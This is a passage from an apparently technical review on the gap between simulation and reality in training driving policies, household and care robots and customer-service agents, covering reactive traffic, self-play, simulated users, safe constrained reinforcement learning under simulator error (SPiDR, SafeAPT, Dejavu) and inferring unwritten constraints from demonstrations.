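The recordings have gaps and errors. *TerraZero* (2026) notes that Waymo's public dataset contains very few cyclists. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a scene in which sensor noise made a recorded vehicle appear to hit the edge of the road. Models that hit the edge could score higher for realism than models that avoided it.

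Training with reactive traffic seems to help, though the size of the benefit varies. In *SimScale* (2025), replacing non-reactive with reactive traffic raised the driving scores of two policies from 43.7 to 44.4 and from 45.6 to 46.7, with slightly less simulated data. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found an improvement of more than 23 per cent in the first second of driving. Over longer runs, the most robust policy was trained with half reactive and half replayed traffic. The researchers suspect that the reactive road users became too passive after a few seconds, while the replayed ones stayed assertive.

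### Self-play

In self-play, copies of the policy control the other road users, so nobody has to model them separately. The traffic around the policy improves as the policy does.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used one neural network to control every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called Gigaflow. To create variety, they gave each road user different reward settings. Some drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Each could observe only its own settings, so it had to cope with neighbours it couldn't predict. The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors, without using any recordings of people.

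The policy then beat the best earlier policies on three driving benchmarks, including two built from recorded human traffic. In one of these, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. In the other, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. Four of those happened because simulated pedestrians, who couldn't react, walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving out of the way.

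This is strong evidence that a policy can learn a lot about avoiding human traffic without seeing any. Much of driving is the same whoever else is on the road, since a car that pulls out in front of you is dangerous whether a person or a program is driving it.

In the same work, the policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. This figure is harder to interpret because the policy shared the road with copies of itself, all set to prioritise safety. The researchers acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and largely left out the problem of perceiving the road.

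Copies can also develop customs that people don't share. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar but much smaller policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use them. They built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, which a human driver on either road would probably not have expected. When the researchers hid the side road's yield lines, the outcome changed in only one scene.

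The pedestrians in this simulator followed fixed paths. In 64 test scenes with someone walking over a crossing, the car stopped in 14 per cent, passed in front of the pedestrian in 15 per cent, and passed behind them in 71 per cent. Passing behind someone is efficient and safe if they can't turn back. Real pedestrians sometimes step back when a car frightens them, which could put them in its path.

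Cornelisse and colleagues add a small amount of human driving to self-play. They first train a second network, τ, to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then train the driving policy π to minimise

self-play loss + w × D(τ, π)

Here D measures how much the two networks' choices differ in the situations the policy encounters, and w sets the weight of that difference. The policy can still learn from self-play, but the weighted term penalizes it for driving unlike a person.

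Among replayed human traffic, a policy trained only by self-play caused a collision in 2.1 per cent of scenes. A policy that used 30 minutes of human data to stay close to human driving caused one in 0.7 per cent. Its collisions were also less violent, with 2 per cent changing a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23 per cent for self-play alone. It took longer to finish a run, averaging 64 steps instead of 38.

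In their results, a policy trained only against replays caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of replayed scenes, a lower rate than any version of self-play. When the other drivers could react, its rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. The self-play policy with 30 minutes of human data caused more collisions among replays (0.7 per cent) than in self-play (0.2 per cent). A very good score among simulated people who can't react may therefore mean that the policy has learned to depend on their not reacting.

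The researchers used replays and simple car-following programs in place of human drivers, and they say they don't know how well the results will carry over to roads. Even in simulation, the rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent in the 200 most difficult scenes.

### Avatars in the home

Simulators for household robots need to model people's bodies as well as where they are going. *Habitat 3.0* (2023) puts a robot in simulated homes with humanoid avatars that vary in appearance and movement. In one task, the robot had to find and follow a person, and it learned to keep a safe distance. In another, the two rearranged objects together, and the robot learned to divide up the work.

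A real person, instead of a script, can also control the avatar with a keyboard or a virtual-reality headset. Researchers can then see how the robot responds when the person changes their mind or picks up the object it was about to fetch. But a person at a keyboard can't trip over the robot or feel crowded by it in a narrow kitchen, so they may tolerate behaviour they would hate at home.

### Simulated customers

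Software agents also practise on simulated people, usually played by a language model. In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, the model playing the customer receives instructions such as "change this flight" and chats with the agent, which has to follow company rules and update a database. The test involves no physics, so researchers can replace the simulated customer with a person and keep everything else the same.

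Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Most general-purpose language models playing the customer made the agent's job easier than people did.

A possible reason is that simulated customers write differently from people. People sent short messages 29 per cent of the time, and the model GPT-4o did so 1 per cent. People were polite in 15 per cent of their messages, and GPT-4o in 49 per cent. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number at the start, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, but simulated customers often politely suggested another approach. An agent trained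 with such customers would get little practice at asking for missing details or dealing with annoyed people.

In a small trial, the researchers told the model to act more like a person, using instructions based on the differences they had found. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

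The automatic check of success was also unreliable. People judged the agent successful in 71 per cent of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it passed. Making the simulated customers more realistic would therefore not be enough, because training that relied on this check would still reward the wrong conversations.

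Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, show that a simulated average close to the real one can hide large errors. They chose 18 shopping tasks evenly spread across six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated customer to those it always completed, which set the average simulated success rate at 50 per cent. With American participants, the average was 45.2 per cent. But the agent succeeded with 30.8 per cent of people on the tasks it had never completed in simulation, and with only 39 per cent on those with a simulated rate of 60 per cent.

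Some of the first difference may be luck. The researchers ran each task five times to set its difficulty, and a task with a true success rate of 20 per cent would fail in all five runs about a third of the time.

The agent's success rate also varied among participants. It was 50.6 per cent with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between young participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria were not statistically significant. A single simulated customer can't show any of these differences, and changing the model that plays the customer can move the result by 9 percentage points.

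Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulated customers for quick, repeatable comparisons between many agents. They suggest repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people afterwards, to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

### From simulated patients to real ones

Some robots trained with simulated people have worked well with real ones. *GenPHRI* (2026) used only demonstrations generated in a simulator to train a care robot to bathe people and scratch an itch. The researchers then tried the robot on human participants without further training. In *MATE* (2026), a humanoid robot learned to pick up a bottle that a partner had put down and carry it to a target. Its partner was another humanoid in the simulator and a person in the physical trials.

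| Task | Success with simulated people | Success with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Bathing, person keeps still | 86% | 80% |
| Scratching, person keeps still | 92% | 79% |
| Scratching, person moves an arm | 92% | 63% |
| Picking up and carrying a bottle | 90% | 70% |

The bathing and scratching results are encouraging for robots that had never touched a person. Participants also rated the robot above the midpoint of the scale for how well it followed instructions. When someone keeps still, the robot mostly needs to find their body and move along it, and a simulator can generate many positions for it to practise on.

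The bottle task suits simulation for a similar reason. The human partner varied where and when they put the bottle down, but the robot moved only afterwards, so it had to respond to the bottle's position but not to the person's movements. With ten trials in each setting, the difference between 90 and 70 per cent is two trials and could easily be chance. The switch from a simulated robot to a physical one could also explain it.

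When participants in *GenPHRI* moved an arm during scratching, the robot's success rate fell by 16 percentage points, but it was 92 per cent under simulated disturbances. Those disturbances evidently didn't capture how people move. Random shoves, like those applied to AIREC's simulated patient, have the same weakness because they don't depend on what the robot has just done. The participants moved when the researchers asked them to, but a patient at home might pull an arm away because the sponge is cold or the robot is pressing too hard.

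## Keeping a stated requirement satisfied when the simulator is inaccurate

A robot can break a correctly written rule if the simulator models floors, tyres or motors inaccurately. Suppose a delivery robot must stay out of a marked strip in front of the lift doors, and the simulator assigns a cost of 1 to every time step it spends there. At its approach speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot needs 19 cm to stop on the simulated floor, so it learns to brake 25 cm before the strip. The real floor is polished and gives half the grip, so the robot needs 38 cm to stop and slides 13 cm into the strip.

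Training makes this kind of failure likely. It lets the policy use the whole budget, so the policy tends to end up just inside the limit, where a small error in the wrong direction breaks the rule. Training also favours actions with a low simulated cost, including those whose cost is low only because the simulator is wrong. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) warns that a trained policy may often visit situations where the simulator understates the cost.

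The robot may still deliver every parcel while violating the requirement. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, notes that unsafe behaviour can persist in runs that count as successes. In the *MANIGUARD* trials, the simulator predicted success on the physical arm far better than it predicted violations.

### Training in many simulators at once

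Engineers can try to make the simulator match the machine by measuring friction, masses and motor strength, a process called system identification. Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, point out that these values change with temperature, humidity and wear, so a careful measurement may not stay correct.

Domain randomisation means training across many versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real machine falls somewhere among them. Some engineers vary the visuals, such as textures, lighting and camera positions, while others vary the physics. Researchers training a five-fingered robot hand varied the size and mass of objects, the friction of surfaces, joint damping and motor strength. Zhao and colleagues found that domain randomisation was already the most widely used transfer method in 2020. *Physical AI*,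 a 2026 survey, describes a version that starts from measured values and widens or narrows each range according to how well the policy performs at its edges.

The obvious way to add a safety requirement is to average the cost over all the simulators. If ξ is one set of physical settings, the problem becomes

maximise E_ξ[J_r(π, ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_c(π, ξ)] ≤ d

A robot can stay within its budget on average across floors but exceed it on one of them, just as it can across rollouts. Suppose the delivery robot trains on carpet, vinyl and wet tile, and spends an average of 1, 3 and 20 steps per delivery, respectively, in the forbidden strip. The overall average is 8, which is within a budget of 10. If the lobby has wet tile, the robot will average 20 steps there, twice the budget.

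Averaging isn't the only problem, because all the simulators may be wrong in the same direction. As and colleagues prove this with a small example in which a machine chooses once between two actions. Each can lead to a state that earns reward but also incurs cost. With numbers filled in, the chances of reaching that state are:

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| In every simulator | 51% | 50% |
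| In the real world | 52% | 51% |

The budget allows a 51 per cent chance. Action A earns more than action B and exactly meets the budget in simulation, so training picks it. In the real world, action A exceeds the budget and only action B is safe. Every simulator is within one percentage point of reality, but no way of weighting them would help.

### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues start from an inequality that limits how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

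J_c^real(π) ≤ J_c^sim(π) + (γL / (1 − γ)) × G(π)

Costs are discounted totals with discount factor γ, and J_c^sim is their average over the randomised simulators. G(π) is the average gap between simulated and real dynamics over the states that the policy visits in simulation. For a single state and action, the gap is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, which is roughly how far the simulator's predictions would have to shift to match reality. L is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit.

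Suppose γ is 0.99, L is 1, the average gap is 0.01, the simulated cost is 9.5 and the budget is 10. The multiplier is 0.99 × 1 / 0.01 = 99, so the bound is

9.5 + 99 × 0.01 = 10.49

The policy meets its budget in simulation with some margin, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will be safe on the machine. Nor does the bound show that the policy is unsafe, since the real cost may be well below 10.49. To lower the bound to 10, the designers would have to reduce the simulated cost to 9.01 or roughly halve the gap. Safety is much harder to guarantee for tasks with longer horizons. With γ at 0.999, the multiplier is 999, and the same gap gives a bound of 19.49.

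One remedy would be to train with a budget of 9.01 instead of 10. Another is to train the policy to avoid situations in which the simulator is inaccurate, as SPiDR does. This lowers the policy's bound because G(π) depends on the situations the policy encounters.

### Using disagreement as a warning

SPiDR stands for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization". Ideally, it would add a penalty to the cost of every action, in proportion to the largest gap between any of the simulators and the world. Nobody can calculate that gap without data from the real machine, so As and colleagues use the disagreement between simulators as a stand-in. The cost during training becomes

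c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + β v(s, a)

Here v(s, a) is the variance of the simulators' predictions of the next state, added up over all the variables that describe the state. The weight β sets how pessimistic the training is. (The paper calls it λ, the letter used above for the Lagrange multiplier.)

The delivery robot would train like this:

1. The program draws many simulators with different physical settings to run deliveries in. For each of these it also draws a group of n others.
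2. The policy chooses an action, such as braking 25 cm from the strip, and the main simulator moves the robot.
3. The n other simulators each predict the next state from the same starting point. If some have the robot sliding and others have it stopping, v is large.
4. The program records the cost plus β times v.
5. An ordinary CMDP method trains the policy on these records.

Braking late now counts heavily against the robot even if it stays out of the strip in most simulators, so it learns to brake earlier or approach more slowly. On carpet, where the simulators agree, it can keep its speed.

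The method differs from standard domain randomisation only in the cost it records, so it is easy to adopt. In three simulated tasks, groups of eight or more simulators kept the cost within budget, and using up to 32 barely lengthened training. Most runs finished in under an hour on one graphics card.

Disagreement between simulators is an imperfect measure. It partly reflects ordinary randomness, since simulators that all give a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will still produce different flips. More seriously, simulators that share an error agree with each other, so their disagreement doesn't reveal it. In their conference slides, As and colleagues call disagreement "a good heuristic".

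### What the theorem assumes

As and colleagues prove that any solution to the training problem with the ideal penalty, the one based on the true gap, keeps the real cost within budget. The theorem assumes that:

- some policy can satisfy the penalised constraint
- the simulators and the world have the same states, actions, reward, cost function and starting conditions, and differ only in how one state leads to the next
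- the gap between them is finite everywhere
- the expected future cost changes smoothly with the state, so that L is finite

Taken literally, the theorem's smoothness assumption excludes the simplest kind of cost function, which counts unsafe steps. A robot just outside the marked strip and a robot just inside it are in nearly identical states, but the first has a cost of 0 at that step and the second has a cost of 1. No finite L satisfies the assumption when the cost jumps like this.

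A further theorem connects the ideal penalty to the one the program can calculate. It shows that, with high probability, the largest gap is at most a multiple of v plus some error terms. Drawing more simulators shrinks some of these terms, but one remains however many are drawn, because it depends on how far the real world is from the randomised simulators as a group. A large enough β can cover this term too, but the designers would need to know that distance to choose β.

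The theorem also assumes that this distance, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is small. The divergence is infinite if something can happen in the world but has zero probability in every simulator, so the assumption excludes unmodelled interactions like the tipping wheelchair in Miller and colleagues' work. If every simulator fixes the chair to the floor, they all predict that it will stay upright, and its position adds nothing to v however hard the robot pushes. SPiDR can protect a requirement against misjudged friction, but this proof doesn't cover effects that all the simulators leave out.

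### A race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues tested policies on two physical machines. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving its arena, and the cost of a collision rose with the car's kinetic energy. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow commands to walk and turn, with a cost of 1 for every step in which a joint came too close to its limit. They ran five trials of each policy on the car and ten on the Go1, and trained each version of the method with five random seeds.

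Policies from standard domain randomisation met the constraint in simulation but broke it by a wide margin on both machines. SPiDR's policies met it on both machines, and the result on the Go1 also held with a different training algorithm.

Caution did little to reduce task performance in these tests. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to hardware. On the car, SPiDR did better at the task as well, because its slower policies stopped at the goal while the others often overshot it.

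As and colleagues also compared SPiDR with RAMU, an earlier method that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. RAMU's policies followed the Go1's commands in about 12 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, whereas SPiDR's completed every trial. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator with its default settings, which makes the comparison less decisive. They think RAMU might transfer better if combined with domain randomisation.

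A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget. On the race car, budgets of 7.5 and 0 lowered the real cost but didn't bring it within the limit. With a budget of 0, the training method never found a policy that met the constraint in simulation. A smaller budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

The six simulated benchmarks allowed a more controlled test. In five of them, the researchers changed physical settings that were fixed in training, such as the friction under a four-legged robot or the length of a walking robot's torso. In the sixth, a simulated version of the race car, they trained with a model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground and tested with one that included it. SPiDR met the constraint in all six tasks, while policies trained with standard domain randomisation or in a single simulator broke it in all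 six. On the race car, the policy trained with domain randomisation still broke the constraint after the researchers widened the randomised range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

These results go further than the theory. The simulators in the group didn't vary tyre grip, yet penalising their disagreement still protected the car when grip mattered. A plausible reason is that a car moving fast or turning sharply is sensitive to many settings at once, so disagreement about the throttle also occurs where tyre grip would cause trouble. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, disagreement was highest when the pole was nearly upright, where small errors matter most. The simulators might not disagree in this way when a wheelchair is about to tip.

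The safe result also depended on choosing β well. On the race car, β = 45 kept the cost within budget and still let the car reach its goal. Engineers start with a value high enough to be safe, test the policy on the real machine, and lower β until the real cost comes close to the budget. According to As and colleagues, the first deployment is safe if the starting value is large enough, but engineers have to judge from experience how large that is. The later trials are meant to improve performance, and they deliberately bring the machine closer to its limit. That is reasonable for a toy car, but trials with a patient in the robot's arms would need more protection than a cautious starting value.

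### Preparing for the worst simulator

An older approach requires the policy to stay within budget in the worst environment the designers consider possible. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues combined this idea with the CMDP in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020). They knew of no earlier study of how a changed environment affects an agent's ability to satisfy its constraints.

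Their method starts with an uncertainty set P, containing every version of the dynamics that the policy should withstand. The problem is then:

maximise min over p in P of J_r(π, p), subject to max over p in P of J_c(π, p) ≤ d

The delivery robot, with costs of 1, 3 and 20 on its three floors, would fail this constraint because of the wet tile. During training, the penalty for a violation rises whenever the worst-case cost is over budget, so the robot would have to slow down until it spent no more than 10 steps in the strip on wet tile. Unless it could recognise the floor, it would drive just as slowly on carpet.

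To keep the calculation manageable, Mankowitz and colleagues assume that an imaginary opponent can choose different dynamics at every step, which makes the method even more pessimistic. For example, the opponent could make the floor slippery only when the robot brakes, which wouldn't happen on a real floor. The worst dynamics for reward may also differ from the worst dynamics for cost, so the policy can give up performance to prepare for two conditions that could never occur together. A milder version applies the worst case only to the cost and uses the normal dynamics for the reward. The researchers recommend it when changes to the machine affect safety much more than performance.

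In tests on simulated carts, walkers and four-legged robots, with changes such as a heavier pole or a longer thigh, both versions handled the changes better than methods that ignored them. Neither version was tested on a physical machine.

Later researchers have tried to make robust training problems easier to solve. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) presents a method that doesn't rely on the zero duality gap that ordinary CMDPs have. As and colleagues accept that robust methods can give proofs of safety, but argue that few engineers use them because they require major changes to existing ways of training robots.

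The designers still have to choose the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes it as the set of all plausible transition probabilities, for example those that fit a historical dataset. If the designers built the set from deliveries made during a dry summer, it might not cover wet floors, and the worst case would then still assume a dry floor.

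### Letting real data correct the simulator

The designers could find out which floor they have by taking a few measurements in the real lobby. Engineers already mix real and simulated data to improve performance. *Physical AI* reports a method that trained on both and raised average success across six real tasks from 45 to 83 per cent. But collecting real data can be dangerous if it requires running an untested policy.

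*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) deals with an inaccurate simulator by preparing many policies in simulation, each aimed at a different outcome. In one task, a robot arm hits an ice-hockey puck towards a target without letting it get too close to the edge of the table, and each policy sends the puck to a different spot. The program tests each policy under several levels of friction and records that policy's worst safety score.

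On the physical arm, the program keeps two statistical models, one predicting each policy's reward and the other its safety. Both start from the simulated results, and the program updates them after every real shot. If the puck slides further than expected, the predicted safety of similar policies drops. Before each shot, the program rules out any policy whose safety score might fall below the limit, given the uncertainty in the prediction, and picks the most promising of the rest.

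The researchers ran eight experiments of 15 shots each with the full method and compared it with three alternatives:

| Method | Violations per experiment | Best reward before any violation (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.97 |
| Without updating the safety model | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| With only one friction level in simulation | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| Without the prepared collection of policies | 0.72 | 0.43 |

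The collection of policies came from simulators with varied friction, but the robot still broke the limit 4.4 times per experiment when it relied on the simulated safety scores. Learning from real shots also improved the reward, so caution had no obvious downside here. The main limitation is that the robot can choose only from policies in its collection, which may not include the best one.

Even so, SafeAPT can't guarantee a run without violations. It had none in 120 physical shots, but if we treat the shots as independent, the true violation rate could still be about 2.5 per cent. In a simulated reaching task, it averaged one violation every three experiments. A puck that slides too far does no harm, but a care robot that learned safe grip limits this way might bruise several patients first.

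*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Dejavu, a method that estimates a new policy's cost without ever trying the policy out. Dejavu requires a policy that already works safely in the real world, and it reweights data from that policy to make the estimate.

Suppose the delivery robot now brakes late on 20 per cent of its approaches to the lift and enters the strip on 30 per cent of those. It never enters when it brakes early, so it enters on 6 per cent of approaches overall. A new policy from the simulator would brake late on 40 per cent of approaches, twice as often, so the program counts each of those violations twice and estimates a rate of 12 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, the designers can reject the new policy before the robot uses it.

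Dejavu calculates an upper limit on the new policy's cost that allows for chance, and approves the policy only if that limit is within budget. It can repeat the test whenever new data arrives. It divides a fixed risk of error among all future tests, so the chance of ever deploying an unsafe policy stays below a chosen level, which was 10 per cent in the experiments. This guarantee holds even when the simulator is poor, but a poor simulator produces worse candidate policies, which need more real data to pass or never pass.

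The weights multiply over several steps, so a run of ten actions, each twice as likely under the new policy as under the old one, has a weight of 1,024. A few unusual runs could then determine the estimate. Each new policy must therefore stay close to the old one, which makes change slow. The method also can't assess an action that the old policy never takes.

Tangri and Calliess compared Dejavu with other methods on three benchmarks, using a second simulator in place of the real world. Constrained Policy Optimization, training directly in that second simulator, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit. Dejavu and SPiDR both stayed safe, and Dejavu earned more. But Dejavu could use up to 10 million steps of "real" data, while SPiDR had none. At 50 steps a second, that would be about 56 hours of driving. A fleet of delivery robots could collect that much in a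 day of ordinary work, but a laboratory with one humanoid would find it harder.

Dejavu also assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed and that separate runs are independent. But floors wear smooth and children learn a robot's habits, so a certificate might not hold six months later.

### A guarantee about the written requirement

These methods handle inaccurate dynamics differently, but they all take the cost function as given. In *SPiDR*, the simulated and real problems have the same states and cost c, and differ only in the transitions between states. Tangri and Calliess also let the starting conditions differ. *SafeAPT* gives the robot its safety score in advance. The guarantees therefore apply to J_c, the cost that someone wrote down.

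A proof that J_c^real(π) ≤ d does not limit J_h^real(π), the real amount of a harm that nobody wrote down. If SPiDR kept the delivery robot's furniture constraint satisfied in the real building with no violations, the certificate would be correct, but the robot would still take its shortcut through the children's play area.

The inequality between simulated and real cost also requires the simulator and the real world to share the same states. It doesn't apply to the simulator without ambulances, where an ambulance and a large white van are the same state. Adding "give way to ambulances" to the specification wouldn't help, and disagreement between the simulators wouldn't reveal the omission.

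Pessimism may sometimes protect people by accident. If the simulators include pedestrians and give different predictions of where they will walk, a robot that avoids such differences will tend to avoid pedestrians. But pessimism can also endanger people. Suppose the simulators give different predictions for braking on the polished floor of the corridor around the play area, but the same predictions for braking on the play area's carpet. The penalty then makes the corridor look risky for the furniture and the play area look safe. This gives a robot that would otherwise have gone around the children a reason to drive through them, and that reason gets stronger as its designers make it more cautious about the furniture.

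## Learning requirements that nobody wrote down

None of those methods would keep the delivery robot out of the play area, because its designers forgot to require it. But suppose human porters used to deliver the parcels, and they always walked around the play area even though cutting through would have saved them two seconds. Their detour is evidence of a rule, and a program could infer the missing requirement from it.

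### Constraints inferred from a detour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain people's behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known, for example "deliver quickly", and infers prohibitions that would explain why skilled people earned less of it than they could have. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) gives a way to calculate these prohibitions.

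They assume that people tend to choose good routes but don't always choose the best one. The probability of a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = e^R(ξ) / Z

where Z is the sum of e^R over all possible routes. A constraint removes some routes, which makes Z smaller and the remaining routes more likely. The program therefore looks for the constraint that removes the most probable routes without removing any that a person actually took.

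Suppose a porter loses one point per second and can go through the play area in 98 seconds, along the corridor in 100, or past the loading bay in 104. Suppose also that ten porters all take the corridor.

| Forbidden | Chance that one porter takes the corridor | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.9% | Less than one in a billion |
| Loading bay | 11.9% | Less than one in a billion |
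| Play area | 98.2% | 83% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the play area explains the porters' behaviour well, while forbidding the loading bay explains almost nothing because hardly anyone would go that way anyway. But forbidding both fits best. For any set of demonstrations, the best-fitting constraint forbids everything that nobody did, so a robot following it could never do anything new.

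Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time, starting with the one that explains the most, and stopping when the next would barely improve the fit. With their threshold, the program would forbid the play area and stop. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the choice as a trade-off between the probability of the demonstrations and the number of constraints, where someone has to set the weight between the two.

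Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid. Simulated agents took short routes from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right while obeying hidden bans on certain squares, moves and marked features. The program recovered bans of all three kinds from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never do. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it matched the behaviour closely but inferred many constraints that didn't exist.

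They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The program correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the room, but it also wrongly marked three free squares.

### What the porters can't show

The missed diagonal move does no harm to an agent with the same task as the demonstrators. But a robot can do things that people can't or wouldn't do. For example, a porter on foot can't roll over someone's toes, so a robot couldn't learn to avoid doing so from any number of recorded deliveries.

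Several constraints can also explain the same detour equally well. The porters may be keeping out of the play area, keeping their trolleys off the carpet, or keeping away from children. If the children are always on the carpet in the play area, all three rules exclude the same routes. A robot that learned the carpet rule would not avoid a child who wandered into the corridor. To tell the rules apart, the program needs a demonstration in which they differ, such as a porter stepping aside for a child in the corridor. Somebody must also have thought to include "close to a child" in the program's list of possible constraints.

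The method is also fragile because every demonstration has to obey the constraint. If a porter cuts through the play area in even one demonstration, the method completely rules out a ban on crossing it. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement in later work.

Demonstrations do have one great advantage over methods that work only with simulators, because they can reveal dangers the simulator leaves out. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. In the real world, a lion sits on the shorter one, but the simulator has no lions. An expert who knows about the lion takes the longer bridge. An agent that compares this route with the one its reward favours can learn to avoid the shorter bridge without encountering a lion. Similarly, recordings of nurses who never push hard against a wheelchair might have taught AIREC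 not to, even though the simulated chair couldn't tip.

Their method replaces the list of possible constraints with a neural network, ζ. For each state and action, ζ gives a number near 1 if the action seems permitted and near 0 if it seems forbidden. Training repeats a cycle:

1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible while avoiding what ζ currently forbids.
2. Collect runs from that policy and compare them with the expert's.
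3. Lower ζ for what the policy does and the expert doesn't, and raise it for what the expert does. An extra term pushes ζ towards 1, so that it forbids as little as possible.

In the main tests, two simulated robots earned reward for covering distance and could move backwards more easily than forwards. A hidden constraint barred them from going more than 3 units behind the starting point. Agents trained with ζ earned about as much reward as the expert while obeying the constraint.

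### Moving a prohibition to another robot

Anwar and colleagues then tested an idea close to Ray and colleagues' conjecture that prohibitions carry over between tasks better than rewards do. They took the constraint learned from a four-legged robot called Ant and gave it to an Ant with two disabled legs and to a simple robot called Point, whose task was to move in a circle. Both new agents reached expert-level performance.

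Two rival methods did much worse. Agents using the constraints these methods learned never violated the real one, but they earned less reward than an agent with no constraint, which suggests that the learned constraints forbade too much. One of the two methods had matched the expert on the original task, so matching an expert on one task is poor evidence that a program has learned the right constraint.

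The result only partly supports the conjecture. The prohibition was just a line on the floor, and the researchers had to restrict ζ to the robot's position for Point because Point has no legs. They also did not test the other half of the conjecture, that a learned reward would have transferred less well.

Expert demonstrations can also be hard to obtain. Low and Kumar point out that people often find it easier to recognise an unsafe run than to perform a safe one. Their program learns from whole runs labelled safe or unsafe. It estimates a probability of safety p_t at each step, given everything that has happened so far, and multiplies them:

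P(run is safe) = p_0 × p_1 × … × p_T

A single step with a probability near zero makes the whole run unsafe. Each label applies to a whole run, so the program has to work out which step was responsible. The runs can come from an agent training without constraints, which will produce plenty of bad examples. For AIREC, a nurse could have labelled the runs in which the robot threw the patient without having to say how the robot should lift a patient. In Low and Kumar's experiments, a program labelled the runs using a rule hidden from the agent. Labels still can't cover harms that don't occur in the runs, such as the tipping wheelchair.

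### Treating the written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) start from the reward the designer wrote and ask what situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while avoiding grass where possible, and it works well in her tests. The robot then meets lava. If it optimises the reward as written, it may drive straight in, because Alice never included a penalty for lava.

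But a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced exactly the same behaviour in Alice's tests, where there wasn't any. The reward she wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot should treat both versions as equally likely. Inverse reward design expresses this as

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the average true reward that the robot would earn in the training environment by following the written one. A larger β means that the robot assumes a more competent designer. The program then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written reward to a range of plausible true ones.

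The robot also has to plan cautiously. Suppose it can reach the target over 10 squares of dirt, or over 4 squares of dirt and 2 of lava. Each square of dirt is worth −1 point, and the values −10, 0 and +10 are equally plausible for a square of lava. The long route always scores −10. The shortcut scores −24, −4 or +16, which averages −4, so a robot that maximises the average drives across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot assumes the worst plausible value and takes the long route.

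They tested this using training maps with no lava and test maps with 5 per cent lava. In the simple version, the robot could tell that lava was a separate kind of terrain, and it avoided lava reliably. In a harder version, it received 50 numbers for each square and no label for lava. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward was fitted directly to those numbers. Every method did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The approach depends on the robot noticing that something is unfamiliar, so it wouldn't help a car that receives identical descriptions of an ambulance and a white van.

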